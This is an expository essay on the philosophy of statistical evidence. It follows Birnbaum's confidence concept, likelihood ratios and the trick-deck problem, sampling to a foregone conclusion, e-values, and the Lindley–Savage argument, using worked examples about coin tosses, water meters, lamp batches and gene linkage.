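The following year Birnbaum replied publicly to the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who had defended the likelihood approach in *Nature* and had credited Birnbaum with analysing its attractions. The blog post *A.Birnbaum* reprints the reply. Birnbaum wrote that he was "not now" among the modern exponents of likelihood, and he crossed out "now" in the copies he sent to colleagues. If there had been "one rock in a shifting scene" of statistical thinking, he wrote, it was the concept by which people usually interpret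 tests and confidence limits.

In the letter Birnbaum also explained that he took techniques for limiting the probability of seriously misleading interpretations from Neyman and Pearson. From the likelihood approach he took some uses of conditionality, and also sufficiency, which leads statisticians to refuse randomised tests. In the fixed plan of twelve coin tosses, for example, rejecting H0 at nine or more heads gives an alpha of 0.073, and rejecting at ten or more gives 0.019. To get exactly 0.05 under Neyman–Pearson theory, a researcher who sees nine heads would use a random device to reject H0 with probability 0.57. Hardly anyone does this, because the device has nothing to do with the coin. Birnbaum called the confidence concept an "incompletely formalized synthesis" of ingredients from incompatible theories, and found it remarkable that it worked so well in practice.

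The philosophy journal *Synthese* received Birnbaum's last paper in October 1975 and published it after his death, together with a symposium of comments and related papers. *Birthday of Allan Birnbaum* (2020) reproduces the editors' note about the publication.

### A condition on concepts of evidence

In *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, Birnbaum (1977) states the confidence concept as a condition, (Conf), for two simple hypotheses. Under (Conf), a concept of evidence is plausible only if its users have a small probability, alpha, of finding strong evidence for H1 over H0 if H0 is true, and a much larger probability, 1 − beta, if H1 is true.

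The limit on alpha rules out concepts that mislead too often. If the chemist with the water meter counted every reading above 0 as strong evidence of contamination, half of all clean samples would provide such evidence.

The confidence concept requires 1 − beta to be much larger than alpha because a small alpha is easy to get. The chemist could ignore the meter, throw a twenty-sided die, and declare strong evidence of contamination whenever it lands on 20. That would be wrong for only 5% of clean samples, but it would also detect only 5% of contaminated ones. Birnbaum thought that traditional significance tests rested on a simpler condition, which requires only that strong evidence against H0 be very improbable if H0 is true. The die satisfies that condition. In practice, statisticians avoided such absurdities by using informal judgement to choose sensible test statistics, without mentioning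 an alternative hypothesis.

(Conf) is a necessary condition, so a concept that meets it could still be a bad one. It does not specify how small alpha must be, how much larger 1 − beta must be, or how strong the evidence from a given reading is. Quite different concepts can meet it, and it provides no reason to prefer one over another. For example, the chemist could keep the cut-off of 1.5, with an alpha of 0.067 and power of 0.933, or could require a likelihood ratio of at least 8, which raises the cut-off to 2.19, with an alpha of 0.014 and power of 0.79.

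(Conf) is also a different sort of claim from the principles in the 1962 argument. Those principles equate two values of Ev, and Giere remarks that Birnbaum was apparently unable to put his concern about misleading evidence in that form. This is not surprising, since (Conf) is about how often a concept of evidence would mislead its users over all the results they might get, and no single pair of results settles that.

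### Deciding to act and deciding that something is true

(Conf) uses the alpha and beta of Neyman–Pearson theory, in which "reject H0" is a decision. Birnbaum thought the word "decision" had obscured the difference between two ideas, and he used two cases to distinguish them.

A lamp manufacturer must decide whether to sell a batch of lamps. H0 is that exactly 4% are defective, and H1 is that exactly 10% are. The manufacturer tests a random sample of 25 and sells the batch if fewer than three are defective. If the batch is large, this rule withholds a 4% batch with probability 0.076 and sells a 10% batch with probability 0.54. Selling and withholding are actions, so the behavioural interpretation fits. The rule might even be a good one if bad batches are rare and faulty lamps are cheap to replace. But the sale of a batch would be very poor evidence that the batch was good, because the rule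 sells more than half of the bad batches.

In the other case, a geneticist wants to know whether two genes are linked, that is, whether they lie on the same chromosome. If they lie on different chromosomes, about half of a parent's offspring will inherit a new combination of the parent's versions of the two genes. If they are close together on one chromosome, far fewer will. Suppose H0 is that the proportion is one half, H1 is that it is one tenth, and the geneticist rejects H0 if at most two of ten offspring have a new combination. Then alpha is 0.055 and beta is 0.070.

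When the geneticist writes in a journal that the data reject H0, readers understand this as a report that the data give considerable but limited support to linkage, which later studies could overturn, and not as an action like selling lamps. This is the evidential interpretation, and Birnbaum called evidence understood this way the confidence concept. He summarised the difference with two phrases he owed to Bernard Norton. In the behavioural case we "decide to" do something, while in the evidential case we "decide that" a hypothesis is true or has strong support.

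Neyman could reply that publishing a statement is also an act. Birnbaum accepts that deciding that the evidence is strong means deciding to make a statement, but he points out that the statement is about a hypothesis and so does not belong with acts such as selling lamps. He also denies that believing a hypothesis has strong support is the same as deciding to act as if it were true. In 1958 Cox had given what seems the better answer, that decision theory takes the possible decisions as given, whereas much of the difficulty in inference is working out which statements are worth making and what they mean. A geneticist deciding whether to publish, for example, first needs to know what the data justify writing.

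Sometimes both interpretations apply to the same data. A new linkage finding may help a family decide whether to have another child, and it also adds to what geneticists know about the chromosome. The two purposes might even lead to the same rule for handling the data, but Birnbaum insists that they are distinct problems and need different concepts.

Birnbaum concluded that there are two Neyman–Pearson theories with the same mathematics. Neyman developed the behavioural one, but Birnbaum found it difficult or impossible to think of a clear example of it in ordinary research. The evidential one has guided most scientists who use tests, although no one has written it down as a theory. Egon Pearson partly agreed. In notes he sent Birnbaum in 1974, he recalled that his own outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential, but that the mathematics had required rules that looked behavioural.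 He added that people had since concentrated on the behavioural reading "to an absurd extent often".

On Neyman's reading, error probabilities clearly matter to a manufacturer who tests thousands of batches and will pay for the mistakes. It is less obvious why they should matter to a geneticist with one study. Birnbaum answers that the long series of studies can be hypothetical. Imagining it helps us understand what an alpha of 0.055 means, but the geneticist need never carry it out. He prefers to treat error probabilities as propensities, or tendencies of a particular set-up to produce certain results. A die, for example, can have a one-in-six chance of landing on 6 even if we throw it once and then destroy it. This makes it legitimate to speak of error probabilities in a single study. It doesn't show that a test's tendency to mislead indicates how strong the evidence is from the result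 it actually gave, and for this Birnbaum relies mainly on examples.

### Reporting a rejection with its error probabilities

On the evidential interpretation, "reject H0" is an incomplete report. Suppose two geneticists reject H0 with an alpha of 0.01. One used a test with a beta of 0.2, so a rejection was 80 times as probable if the genes are linked as if they are not. The other used a test with a beta of 0.99, so a rejection had a probability of 0.01 whether or not the genes are linked, and is no evidence either way. Birnbaum therefore writes a result as (reject H0 for H1, alpha, beta), or as (reject H1 for H0, alpha, beta) if the test favours H0.

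He then graded several such reports as examples of how he would interpret them in a linkage study. The table adds the probability of each report under each hypothesis and the ratio of the two probabilities. He did not calculate either.

| Report | Probability if H0 is true | Probability if H1 is true | Ratio in favour of the supported hypothesis | Birnbaum's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reject H0 for H1, 0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.8 | infinite | conclusive for H1 |
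| (reject H0 for H1, 0.01, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.8 | 80 | very strong for H1 |
| (reject H0 for H1, 0.06, 0.08) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 15 | strong for H1 |
| (reject H1 for H0, 0.06, 0.08) | 0.94 | 0.08 | 12 | strong for H0 |
| (reject H1 for H0, 0, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | weak for H0 |
| (reject H0 for H1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | worthless |

A test with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 0.2 gives conclusive evidence in one direction and weak evidence in the other. Suppose H0 is that a pond contains no newts, and a survey of the pond misses newts 20% of the time when they are there. Finding a newt proves that H0 is false, but finding none is only weak evidence for H0 because the survey may have missed them. A test with error probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 is no better than tossing a fair coin to decide which hypothesis to reject.

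The grades follow the ratios in order, but Birnbaum gives no rule for where one grade ends and the next begins. Later in the paper he calls (reject H0 for H1, 0.1, 0) weak. Its ratio is 10, and he had called a report with a ratio of about 12 strong. He may have been looking mainly at the probability of the error the researcher could be making, since he counts 0.06 and 0.08 as small enough for strong evidence but not 0.1.

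A more serious problem is that the report leaves out the observed result, except for the side of the cut-off on which it fell. The report is therefore as coarse as Neyman's rules, and the chemist must write the same one for a reading of 1.6 as for a reading of 4. In *Blogging Birnbaum*, Mayo makes this her main objection to the graded examples. Two rejections with the same alpha and beta count as equally strong, even if their outcomes and sample sizes make them very unequal tests of the hypothesis. For this reason she finds (Conf) still too "behavioristic", although Birnbaum designed the concept to get away from behaviour.

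### Choosing among the best tests

Neyman and Pearson's theory gives a best test for each alpha, not a single best test of H0 against H1. Birnbaum supposes that in some problem the best tests include those with error probabilities (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). Neither the theory nor the confidence concept determines which one to use, so researchers have to choose, whether or not they notice. Birnbaum calls this aspect of the confidence concept ad hoc. Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, makes the same complaint about Birnbaum's procedures in general.

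The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the chemist buys a more sensitive meter, on which readings for contaminated water are centered on 4 instead of 3. Cut-offs of 2.33, 2 and 1.67 then give almost exactly Birnbaum's three pairs of error probabilities. If a sample reads 2, the test with the cut-off of 2.33 yields (reject H1 for H0, 0.01, 0.05), which by Birnbaum's standards is strong evidence that the water is clean. The test with the cut-off of 1.67 yields (reject H0 for H1, 0.05, 0.01), which is strong evidence that it is contaminated. Yet the reading is halfway between the two means and equally probable under both hypotheses.

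Birnbaum's three-decision test avoids this contradiction by using both tests together. The result is strong evidence for H1 if the strict test, (0.01, 0.05), rejects H0, and strong evidence for H0 if the lenient test, (0.05, 0.01), accepts H0. Any other result is neutral or weak evidence. On the chemist's new meter, these are the readings from 1.67 to 2.33.

To find the error probabilities, suppose first that H0 is true. The strict test rejects it with probability 0.01, and the lenient test with probability 0.05. The lenient test rejects H0 whenever the strict test does, so the probability that only the lenient test rejects it is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If H1 is true, the lenient test keeps H0 with probability 0.01 and the strict test with probability 0.05, so the probability that only the lenient test rejects H0 is again 0.04.

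| Finding | Probability if H0 is true | Probability if H1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for H1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Neutral or weak evidence | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Strong evidence for H0 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Birnbaum calls strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis a major error, and a neutral finding a minor error. Under either hypothesis, a major error has probability 0.01 and a minor error 0.04. Allowing a neutral finding improves on a test with two outcomes, because a researcher can report that a result is ambiguous, and the probability of being seriously misled is still only 0.01.

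But Birnbaum concedes that the choice of two tests is as arbitrary as the choice of one. Adding the (0.02, 0.02) test would split the middle category in two. The half nearer to H1 would have a probability of 0.01 if H0 is true and 0.03 if H1 is true, and the other half the reverse. Nothing in the theory determines when to stop adding tests. The strong categories also remain coarse. On the new meter, a reading of 2.4, with a likelihood ratio of about 5, and a reading of 6, with a ratio of nearly nine million, both count as strong evidence for contamination. Birnbaum acknowledged that the likelihood approach is more elegant in this respect, since it gives a direct and intuitively plausible interpretation to every value of the ratio, but he preferred the confidence concept because it controls the error probabilities.

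Birnbaum acknowledged that he had no precise theory of the confidence concept. He did not claim that anyone could provide one, and he was not sure that further work would change this. He aimed to show that the concept exists and that scientists use it widely. Giere adds that Birnbaum's judgements about evidence all refer to a "research situation", an idea Birnbaum never developed, and that it remained an open question whether anyone could make the evidential interpretation precise and consistent. The confidence concept is therefore hard to test as one would test a theory. A critic can dispute the grades, but Birnbaum's only general claim is the necessary condition.

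### What else a scientific conclusion requires

Even a complete theory of statistical evidence would not settle whether the geneticist should conclude that the genes are linked. Birnbaum follows the statistician John Tukey in holding that a scientific conclusion also depends on whether the statistical model is adequate and whether the conclusion fits other knowledge.

The linkage test shows how either could fail. Its alpha of 0.055 is correct only if offspring with old and new combinations are equally likely to survive until someone counts them. If new combinations often killed the embryo, the geneticist could easily find two or fewer of them among ten offspring even though the genes were on different chromosomes. If earlier work had firmly established that the genes were on different chromosomes, a strong result for linkage might be a reason to look for a mistake in the new study.

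Background knowledge also explains why scientists often treat the two hypotheses differently. H0 and H1 have the same status in the formal theory, but scientists may regard one as established, or at least acceptable, until they have clear and strong evidence against it. Birnbaum holds that this preference comes from their judgement of the subject and lies outside the statistical model. On his account, two geneticists who both report (reject H0 for H1, 0.06, 0.08) therefore have equally strong statistical evidence, but one may reasonably announce a linkage while the other waits for more data.

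## Likelihood ratios and the risk of misleading evidence

Birnbaum's graded reports assign the same strength to every rejection with the same alpha and beta, whether the chemist's reading was 1.6 or 4. Likelihood ratios avoid this because each reading has its own ratio. Birnbaum still abandoned them, because he thought that people who measure evidence this way cannot control how often it misleads them. Whether he was right depends on how many alternatives to H0 are being considered.

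### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated the law of likelihood in 1965. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) quotes it as stating that an observation is evidence for H1 over H0 if it is more probable under H1 than under H0, and that the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. The law goes further than the likelihood principle, which only specifies when two results carry the same evidence. In his 1972 book *Likelihood*, Edwards adopted a similar rule for hypotheses within the same statistical model.

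The statistician Richard Royall built a complete approach on the law in 1997. He separated three questions about an observation: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. Rohde (2004), in *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, illustrates the difference with a medical test that is positive for 95% of people who have a disease and 2% of people who do not. A positive result favours disease by a ratio of 47.5. But if fewer than about 2% of the people tested have the disease, a patient who tests positive still probably does not have it. Whether to treat the patient also depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Royall thinks that only the third question, whose answer here is 47.5, can be answered without considering priors or the harm of mistakes.

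Royall's followers interpret likelihood ratios by comparing them with draws from an urn. One urn contains only white balls, and half the balls in the other are white. Each white ball drawn doubles the ratio in favour of the first urn, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five give 32. Likelihoodists use 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence.

The law also gives them an argument against Neyman–Pearson tests. Suppose that each of 30 trials succeeds with probability 1/4 under H0 and 3/4 under H1. The best test with an alpha of 0.05 rejects H0 if there are twelve or more successes. But twelve successes are 729 times as probable under H0 as under H1, so the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the data favour. A defender of testing can answer that this researcher chose a poor cut-off, since rejecting at fifteen or more would bring alpha down to about 0.003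 and keep beta below 0.001. So the example counts more against routinely fixing alpha at 0.05 and reading every rejection as evidence for H1 than against error probabilities in general.

### Why two simple hypotheses cause no trouble

Giere records that Birnbaum, in his 1964 manuscript, used the name "unbiasedness criterion" for his requirement that there should rarely be strong evidence against a true hypothesis. The criterion applies to every possible value of the parameter θ, so it is demanding when θ has many possible values.

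If there are only two simple hypotheses, likelihood ratios meet the criterion. Write f0(x) and f1(x) for the probabilities of the result x under H0 and H1. To find the average value of the ratio when H0 is true, we multiply each possible ratio by its probability under H0 and add up the products:

Σ f0(x) × [f1(x) / f0(x)] = Σ f1(x) = 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 cannot be 8 or more in over an eighth of cases, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, if H0 is true, the ratio in favour of H1 reaches k with probability at most 1/k. (If H1 allows results that are impossible under H0, the average is below 1, and the bound still holds.)

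The bound is often loose. With the chemist's original meter, clean water produces a ratio of 8 or more with probability 0.014, far below 1/8, and a ratio of 32 or more with probability 0.004.

The bound also holds if the chemist keeps taking readings from a clean sample, planning to stop when the ratio reaches 32. Each sequence of readings that ends this way is at least 32 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The probabilities of these sequences under H1 add up to at most 1, so under H0 they add up to at most 1/32. If the water is contaminated, the ratio grows without limit as readings accumulate, and the chemist will eventually reach 32.

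Likelihood ratios therefore satisfy both halves of Birnbaum's later condition (Conf) in this case, as Pratt pointed out in his comment on the 1977 paper. Birnbaum had already seen this. According to Giere, the only exception to the pessimistic conclusion of the 1964 manuscript was an experiment in which θ has just two possible values.

### Sampling until the result looks strong

Suppose a researcher takes readings with standard deviation 1 and tests H0, that their mean is 0, against the composite alternative that it is any other number. The usual two-sided test rejects H0 at the 0.05 level if the sample mean is at least 1.96 standard errors from 0. The researcher runs this test after every batch of readings and stops at the first rejection.

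Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated in 1969 how often this procedure rejects a true H0. The table combines those of their results that appear in *Sequential Analysis* with matching figures from *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

| Number of equally spaced tests | Probability of rejecting a true H0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
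| 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |

With no limit on the number of tests, the researcher is certain to reject H0 eventually. Frequentists respond by making each test stricter. McPherson showed in 1974 that someone who plans ten tests can keep the overall type I error rate at 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.0107 or less each time, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

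A likelihoodist makes no such correction. The stopping rule multiplies the likelihood of every mean by the same factor, so it drops out of every ratio, like the 220 and 55 in the example of the two coin tossers. The best-supported mean is the sample mean. When it is 1.96 standard errors from 0, the data favour it over 0 by about 6.8 to 1, and at 2.63 standard errors they favour it by 32 to 1. A researcher who keeps sampling will eventually get a sample mean more than any fixed number of standard errors from the true mean, so they can be sure of finding some mean that the data favour over the true one by 32 to 1. The 1/k bound does not prevent this, because the researcher did not choose that mean in advance.

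Statisticians argued about this case at a meeting in 1959, which Mayo describes in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018). Savage argued that significance levels were at fault because they depend on the stopping rule. Armitage replied that anyone who ignores the stopping rule will be misled, including a Bayesian who spreads prior probability evenly over all possible means. Savage answered by proving the 1/k bound for two simple hypotheses, which is correct but does not address Armitage's example. George Barnard, who had taught Savage that stopping rules are irrelevant, said at the meeting that he now believed they were irrelevant only for point alternatives chosen in advance.

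### The trick deck

Royall's own example involves no repeated sampling. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card is 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if it is a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The card therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, above the benchmark for strong evidence. If the card had been the four of clubs, it would have favoured a deck of 52 fours of clubs just as strongly. So even if the deck is ordinary, one draw will always yield strong evidence for some trick deck.

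This is consistent with the 1/k bound, which applies to each alternative separately. If we name the all-aces deck before the draw, an ordinary deck produces a ratio of 52 with probability exactly 1/52 and a ratio of 0 otherwise. The same is true of each of the other 51 trick decks. Exactly one of the 52 must match the card, so the probability that some trick deck gets a ratio of 52 is 1. More generally, if we compare H0 with m alternatives, the probability that at least one ratio reaches k can be as high as m/k, or 1 if m/k is greater than 1.

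Barnard noted in 1972 that H0 always has a better-supported rival, the hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. Hacking gave up the law of likelihood in the same year for a different reason. Suppose an army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and we capture tank 2176. The best-supported total is 2176, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 over 3000. Hacking could construct a pair of hypotheses about a physical measurement with the same ratio, but he saw no reason to think the degree of support was the same in both cases.

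Birnbaum's 1969 example concerns an instrument that is either perfect or very imprecise, with errors of up to about 100 units. We take one reading, say 17, of an unknown quantity. If the instrument is perfect and the true value is 17, this reading was certain. If the instrument is imprecise, the reading had a probability of at most about 0.01, whatever the true value. Every possible reading therefore seems to be strong evidence that the instrument is perfect, even when it is not. Mayo reports that Birnbaum concluded the likelihood concept cannot be interpreted in a way that lets us work out, and so perhaps limit, the probability of misinterpreting the evidence.

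### What likelihoodists reply

Royall accepts the result about the deck. He says that someone who still believes the deck is ordinary has not refuted the evidence, because evidence and belief are different things. Rohde supports this with a Bayesian calculation. Suppose we are 99% sure that the deck is ordinary and divide the remaining 1% equally among the 52 trick decks, about 0.0002 each. After we draw the ace of diamonds, the all-aces deck has the entire 1%, because the card rules out the other 51 trick decks. Its odds against the ordinary deck have risen by a factor of 52, as the law implies. But the probability that the deck is ordinary is still 99%, because the card only identifies which trick deck we would have if we had one.

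This is a good reply, and it shows that the ratio of 52 is not a mistake. The ratio compares two stated hypotheses, the ordinary deck and the deck of aces. "The deck is a trick deck of some kind" is a composite hypothesis, which the law of likelihood does not cover. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’*, makes a related point about Birnbaum's instrument. The question was whether the instrument is precise, but the ratio that troubled Birnbaum compares hypotheses that each specify both a precision and a true value. Lew proposes using only the number of different values observed. A single reading always gives one value, so the ratio is 1. Two different readings would prove that the instrument is imprecise, and two equal ones would favour a perfect instrument by at least 100 to 1. These conclusions are sensible, but the law of likelihood does not require us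 to replace the reading with this count.

Confining the law to simple hypotheses seriously limits its use in ordinary research. In another of Royall's examples, an old treatment succeeds in 20% of patients, and a new one succeeds in nine patients out of 17. A significance test of H0, that the new success rate is at most 0.2, gives a p-value of about 0.003. Royall will not say that the data are strong evidence for a rate above 0.2, because some rates above 0.2 fit badly. For instance, the data favour 0.2 over 0.9 by 22 to 1. Mayo finds this an odd reason to hold back, since a researcher who infers that the rate is above 0.2 does not claim that it could just as well be 0.9.

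Some likelihoodists have therefore extended the law. Bickel's *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* (2014) uses a "general law of likelihood" that compares the best-supported member of each composite hypothesis. For the new treatment, this compares 9/17 with 0.2 and gives a ratio of about 91 in favour of a rate above 0.2. But the same rule makes every card strong evidence that the deck is a trick deck of some kind. Royall avoids that conclusion by refusing to judge composite hypotheses.

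Mayo also objects to leaving the problem to prior beliefs. A hypothesis is equally believable whether a researcher states it in advance or finds it by searching the data, so a low prior cannot account for the difference in how well the researcher has tested it. She asks why likelihoodists cite the 1/k bound if they let researchers undo it by choosing hypotheses after seeing the data. A likelihoodist can answer that the bound is useful for planning an experiment but does not measure the resulting evidence. This is again Royall's separation of questions, and the two sides differ mainly on whether to accept it.

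### Why Birnbaum could not have both

The trick deck gives a short proof that, as Birnbaum argued, the unbiasedness criterion conflicts with the likelihood principle, and so with the conditionality principle, which implies the likelihood principle. Suppose that Ann names the ace of diamonds before the draw and checks only whether the top card is that ace. It is, so her test rejects the ordinary deck in favour of the all-aces deck, with an alpha of 1/52, or 0.019, and a beta of 0. By the standards of Birnbaum's graded examples, this is strong evidence against the ordinary deck.

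Ben turns over the ace of diamonds without naming a card first, and only then thinks of a deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds. For him, as for Ann, the result had probability 1 if the deck is that one, 1/52 if it is ordinary, and 0 if it is any other trick deck. Their likelihood functions are identical, so under the likelihood principle Ben's evidence against the ordinary deck must be as strong as Ann's. The argument works for whatever card Ben turns over, since someone could have named that card in advance. So if the deck is ordinary, Ben is certain to get strong evidence against it, which violates the criterion.

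Birnbaum's trilemma leaves three ways to treat Ben. A likelihoodist treats Ben's evidence as equal to Ann's and accepts that Ben would always find strong evidence against a true hypothesis. An error statistician treats the two differently because their methods mislead at different rates, and must restrict conditionality or sufficiency to do so. A Bayesian can say how the card should change the probability of an ordinary deck, but needs a prior probability for each trick deck. Birnbaum questioned what such priors mean.

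### E-values

Since about 2020, statisticians have developed e-values, which keep the 1/k bound in many of the cases where likelihood ratios lose it. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 under every distribution that H0 allows. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against H0. If H0 is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence against H0. The proof of the bound for likelihood ratios used only the fact that they average 1, so if H0 is true, an e-value also reaches k with probability at most 1/k.

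For a simple H0, every likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative is an e-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, notes that in this sense e-values have existed for a century. The general law of likelihood uses the ratio of the largest likelihoods under the two hypotheses, which is not an e-value. In the deck example, this ratio is always 52, so its average is also 52.

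Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe how to construct an e-value for a composite H0. The numerator is an average of the likelihoods of the alternatives, with weights fixed before the data are seen. The denominator is the largest likelihood that H0 allows. If H0 is true, the denominator is at least the likelihood of the true distribution, so the e-value cannot exceed an ordinary likelihood ratio against the truth, and its average is at most 1. For the new treatment with nine successes in 17 patients, equal weights for all success rates above 0.2 give an e-value of about 33. The general law gave 91, but the e-value comes with a guarantee that, if the true rate is 0.2 or lower, the probability of a value this large is at most 3%.

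The construction also allows optional stopping, because it produces e-processes. An e-process is a sequence of e-values whose average under H0 is at most 1 whatever the stopping rule. If H0 is true, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. Not every sequence of e-values is an e-process, because a researcher could push the average above 1 by stopping when the e-value happens to be large.

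Suppose the researcher who samples until the mean is 1.96 standard errors from 0 stops at the 169th reading. If we weight the alternative means by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the e-value at that point is about 0.52, so the bet has lost money. An e-value of 20, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.05, would have required about 3.35 standard errors. The threshold is higher because the researcher is allowed to stop at any time. An ordinary test with a sample size fixed in advance requires only 1.96.

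The e-value also conforms to the likelihood principle in the case of the two coin tossers with nine heads and three tails. If both give equal weight to every probability of heads above 1/2, both get an e-value of about 2.7, whichever plan they followed, although their p-values were 0.073 and 0.033. An e-value of 2.7 is not much evidence against a fair coin.

Researchers who choose their significance level after seeing the result can also use e-values. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, describe an epidemiologist who rejects at 0.01 if the p-value is 0.01 and at 0.05 if it is 0.05. If she would reject at any level up to 0.10, her actual significance level is 0.10, whatever level she reports. They show that the best rules for such a researcher must be based on e-values. These rules limit her expected loss from false rejections rather than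 the probability of a false rejection.

E-values have weaknesses as measures of evidence. A small e-value need not support H0, because the bet may have been a bad one. For example, a bet that always returns the dollar staked has an e-value of 1 whatever the data are. A large e-value need not support any particular alternative. If a program such as zip can shorten a string of supposedly random bits by ten bits, the e-value against randomness is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but no one would conclude that zip's implicit probability model produced the string. Analysts can also bet differently and so report different e-values for the same data. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on choices. Evans accepts that e-values solve the problem of sampling until rejection, but he doubts that they measure evidence, because the threshold for rejecting H0 is arbitrary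 and e-values do not properly express evidence in favour of H0.

Ann and Ben show how much of Birnbaum's conflict remains. Ann bets her dollar on the ace of diamonds, and when it appears she has an e-value of 52. Ben has named no card, so he has to spread his dollar equally over all 52. He gets one dollar back whichever card appears, so his e-value is always 1 and he never finds strong evidence against an ordinary deck. This satisfies the unbiasedness criterion, but Ann and Ben have identical likelihood functions and different e-values, which violates the likelihood principle. We could restore the principle by making Ann use Ben's weights, but then her correct prediction would not raise her e-value.

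The conflict therefore remains, though the choice is easier to accept than the one Birnbaum described. Ben's weights function like a Bayesian prior over the trick decks, but the 1/k bound holds for any weights he chooses in advance. He does not have to explain what they mean as probabilities, the question Birnbaum thought Bayesians had failed to answer.

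## Decision or evidence: the Lindley-Savage argument and Pratt's objections

Birnbaum also wrote his 1977 paper to answer an argument by Savage and the statistician Dennis Lindley. They held that anyone who chooses tests consistently by their alpha and beta already behaves like a Bayesian. Their argument starts from Birnbaum's admission that Neyman and Pearson's theory does not determine which of the best tests to use. Lindley and Savage asked what a researcher's choices must look like to be consistent with one another.

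### Why consistent choices look Bayesian

Every test of one simple hypothesis against another can be plotted as a point in a square, with alpha along one side and beta along the other. A perfect test is at (0, 0). Researchers prefer lower error probabilities, but they may be indifferent between a test with a lower alpha and one with a lower beta.

Birnbaum restates the argument with two assumptions. One is that the researcher is indifferent between at least two different tests, which Birnbaum finds hard to deny. Everyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), and (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). The tests get steadily worse along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), so somewhere on it there should be a test exactly as good as (0, 0.1).

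The other assumption concerns mixtures. Suppose the researcher is indifferent between tests P and P′. One lottery gives P with probability k and otherwise a third test, R. Another gives P′ with probability k and otherwise R. The researcher should be indifferent between the lotteries, since they differ only in offering P or P′. If R is P itself, the first lottery always gives P, so the researcher must be indifferent between P and any mixture of P and P′.

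A lottery between tests is itself a test, and its error probabilities are weighted averages of theirs. Let P be (0, 0.1), P′ be (0.1, 0) and R be (0.3, 0.2), with k equal to 1/2. The lotteries are the points Q = (0.15, 0.15) and Q′ = (0.2, 0.1). Q lies halfway from P to R, and Q′ halfway from P′ to R, so the line QQ′ is parallel to PP′. Every point between Q and Q′ is a mixture of the two, so the researcher is indifferent among them. By varying k and moving R around the edge of the square, we can fill the square with parallel indifference lines.

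A Bayesian's preferences have the same shape. If p0 and p1 are the prior probabilities of H0 and H1, and L0 and L1 are the losses from wrongly rejecting H0 and wrongly keeping it, the expected loss of a test is

p0 × L0 × alpha + p1 × L1 × beta.

Tests with equal expected loss lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel, so we can work out a researcher's implied weights from a single indifference. A researcher who is indifferent between (0.01, 0.05) and (0.03, 0.01) accepts 0.02 more alpha for 0.04 less beta, so p0 × L0 is twice p1 × L1. If the two losses are equal, the researcher acts as if H0 were twice as probable as H1. Savage told such people that they were Bayesians "whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

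The argument also counts against always setting alpha at 0.05. On the chemist's original meter, where contaminated water reads 3 on average, the cut-off for that alpha is 1.645 and the likelihood ratio there is about 1.5. A Bayesian would choose this cut-off only if p0 × L0 were about 1.5 times p1 × L1. On a meter where contaminated water reads 6 on average, the same cut-off implies that p0 × L0 is about 3,400 times smaller than p1 × L1. The water and the consequences of a mistake are the same on both meters, so the chemist's choices are inconsistent.

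Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, dates the argument to 1955 and says it was partly a reaction to a proposal, which he thought was Erich Lehmann's, to choose between tests using indifference curves. He and Savage showed that the curves had to be parallel straight lines. A test is admissible if no other test lowers one error probability without raising the other. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities.

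### The geneticist who wants a guarantee

Birnbaum accepts the mixture assumption for a lamp manufacturer deciding whether to sell a batch, but rejects it for a geneticist who wants evidence. He uses three tests to explain why. The table gives the evidence each test can produce, with the likelihood ratio for each report in brackets.

| Test | If it rejects H0 | If it keeps H0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | strong for H1 (19) | strong for H0 (19) |
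| (0.1, 0) | weak for H1 (10) | conclusive for H0 |
| (0, 0.1) | conclusive for H1 | weak for H0 (10) |

Suppose geneticists have strong but not conclusive evidence for the locations of all but one of the genetic factors behind a system of immune reactions. The last factor lies on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2. Birnbaum would choose the (0.05, 0.05) test because it guarantees strong evidence either way, so that the whole map would rest on evidence of similar strength. The other two tests might give only weak evidence, and he would be indifferent between them because the situation is symmetrical.

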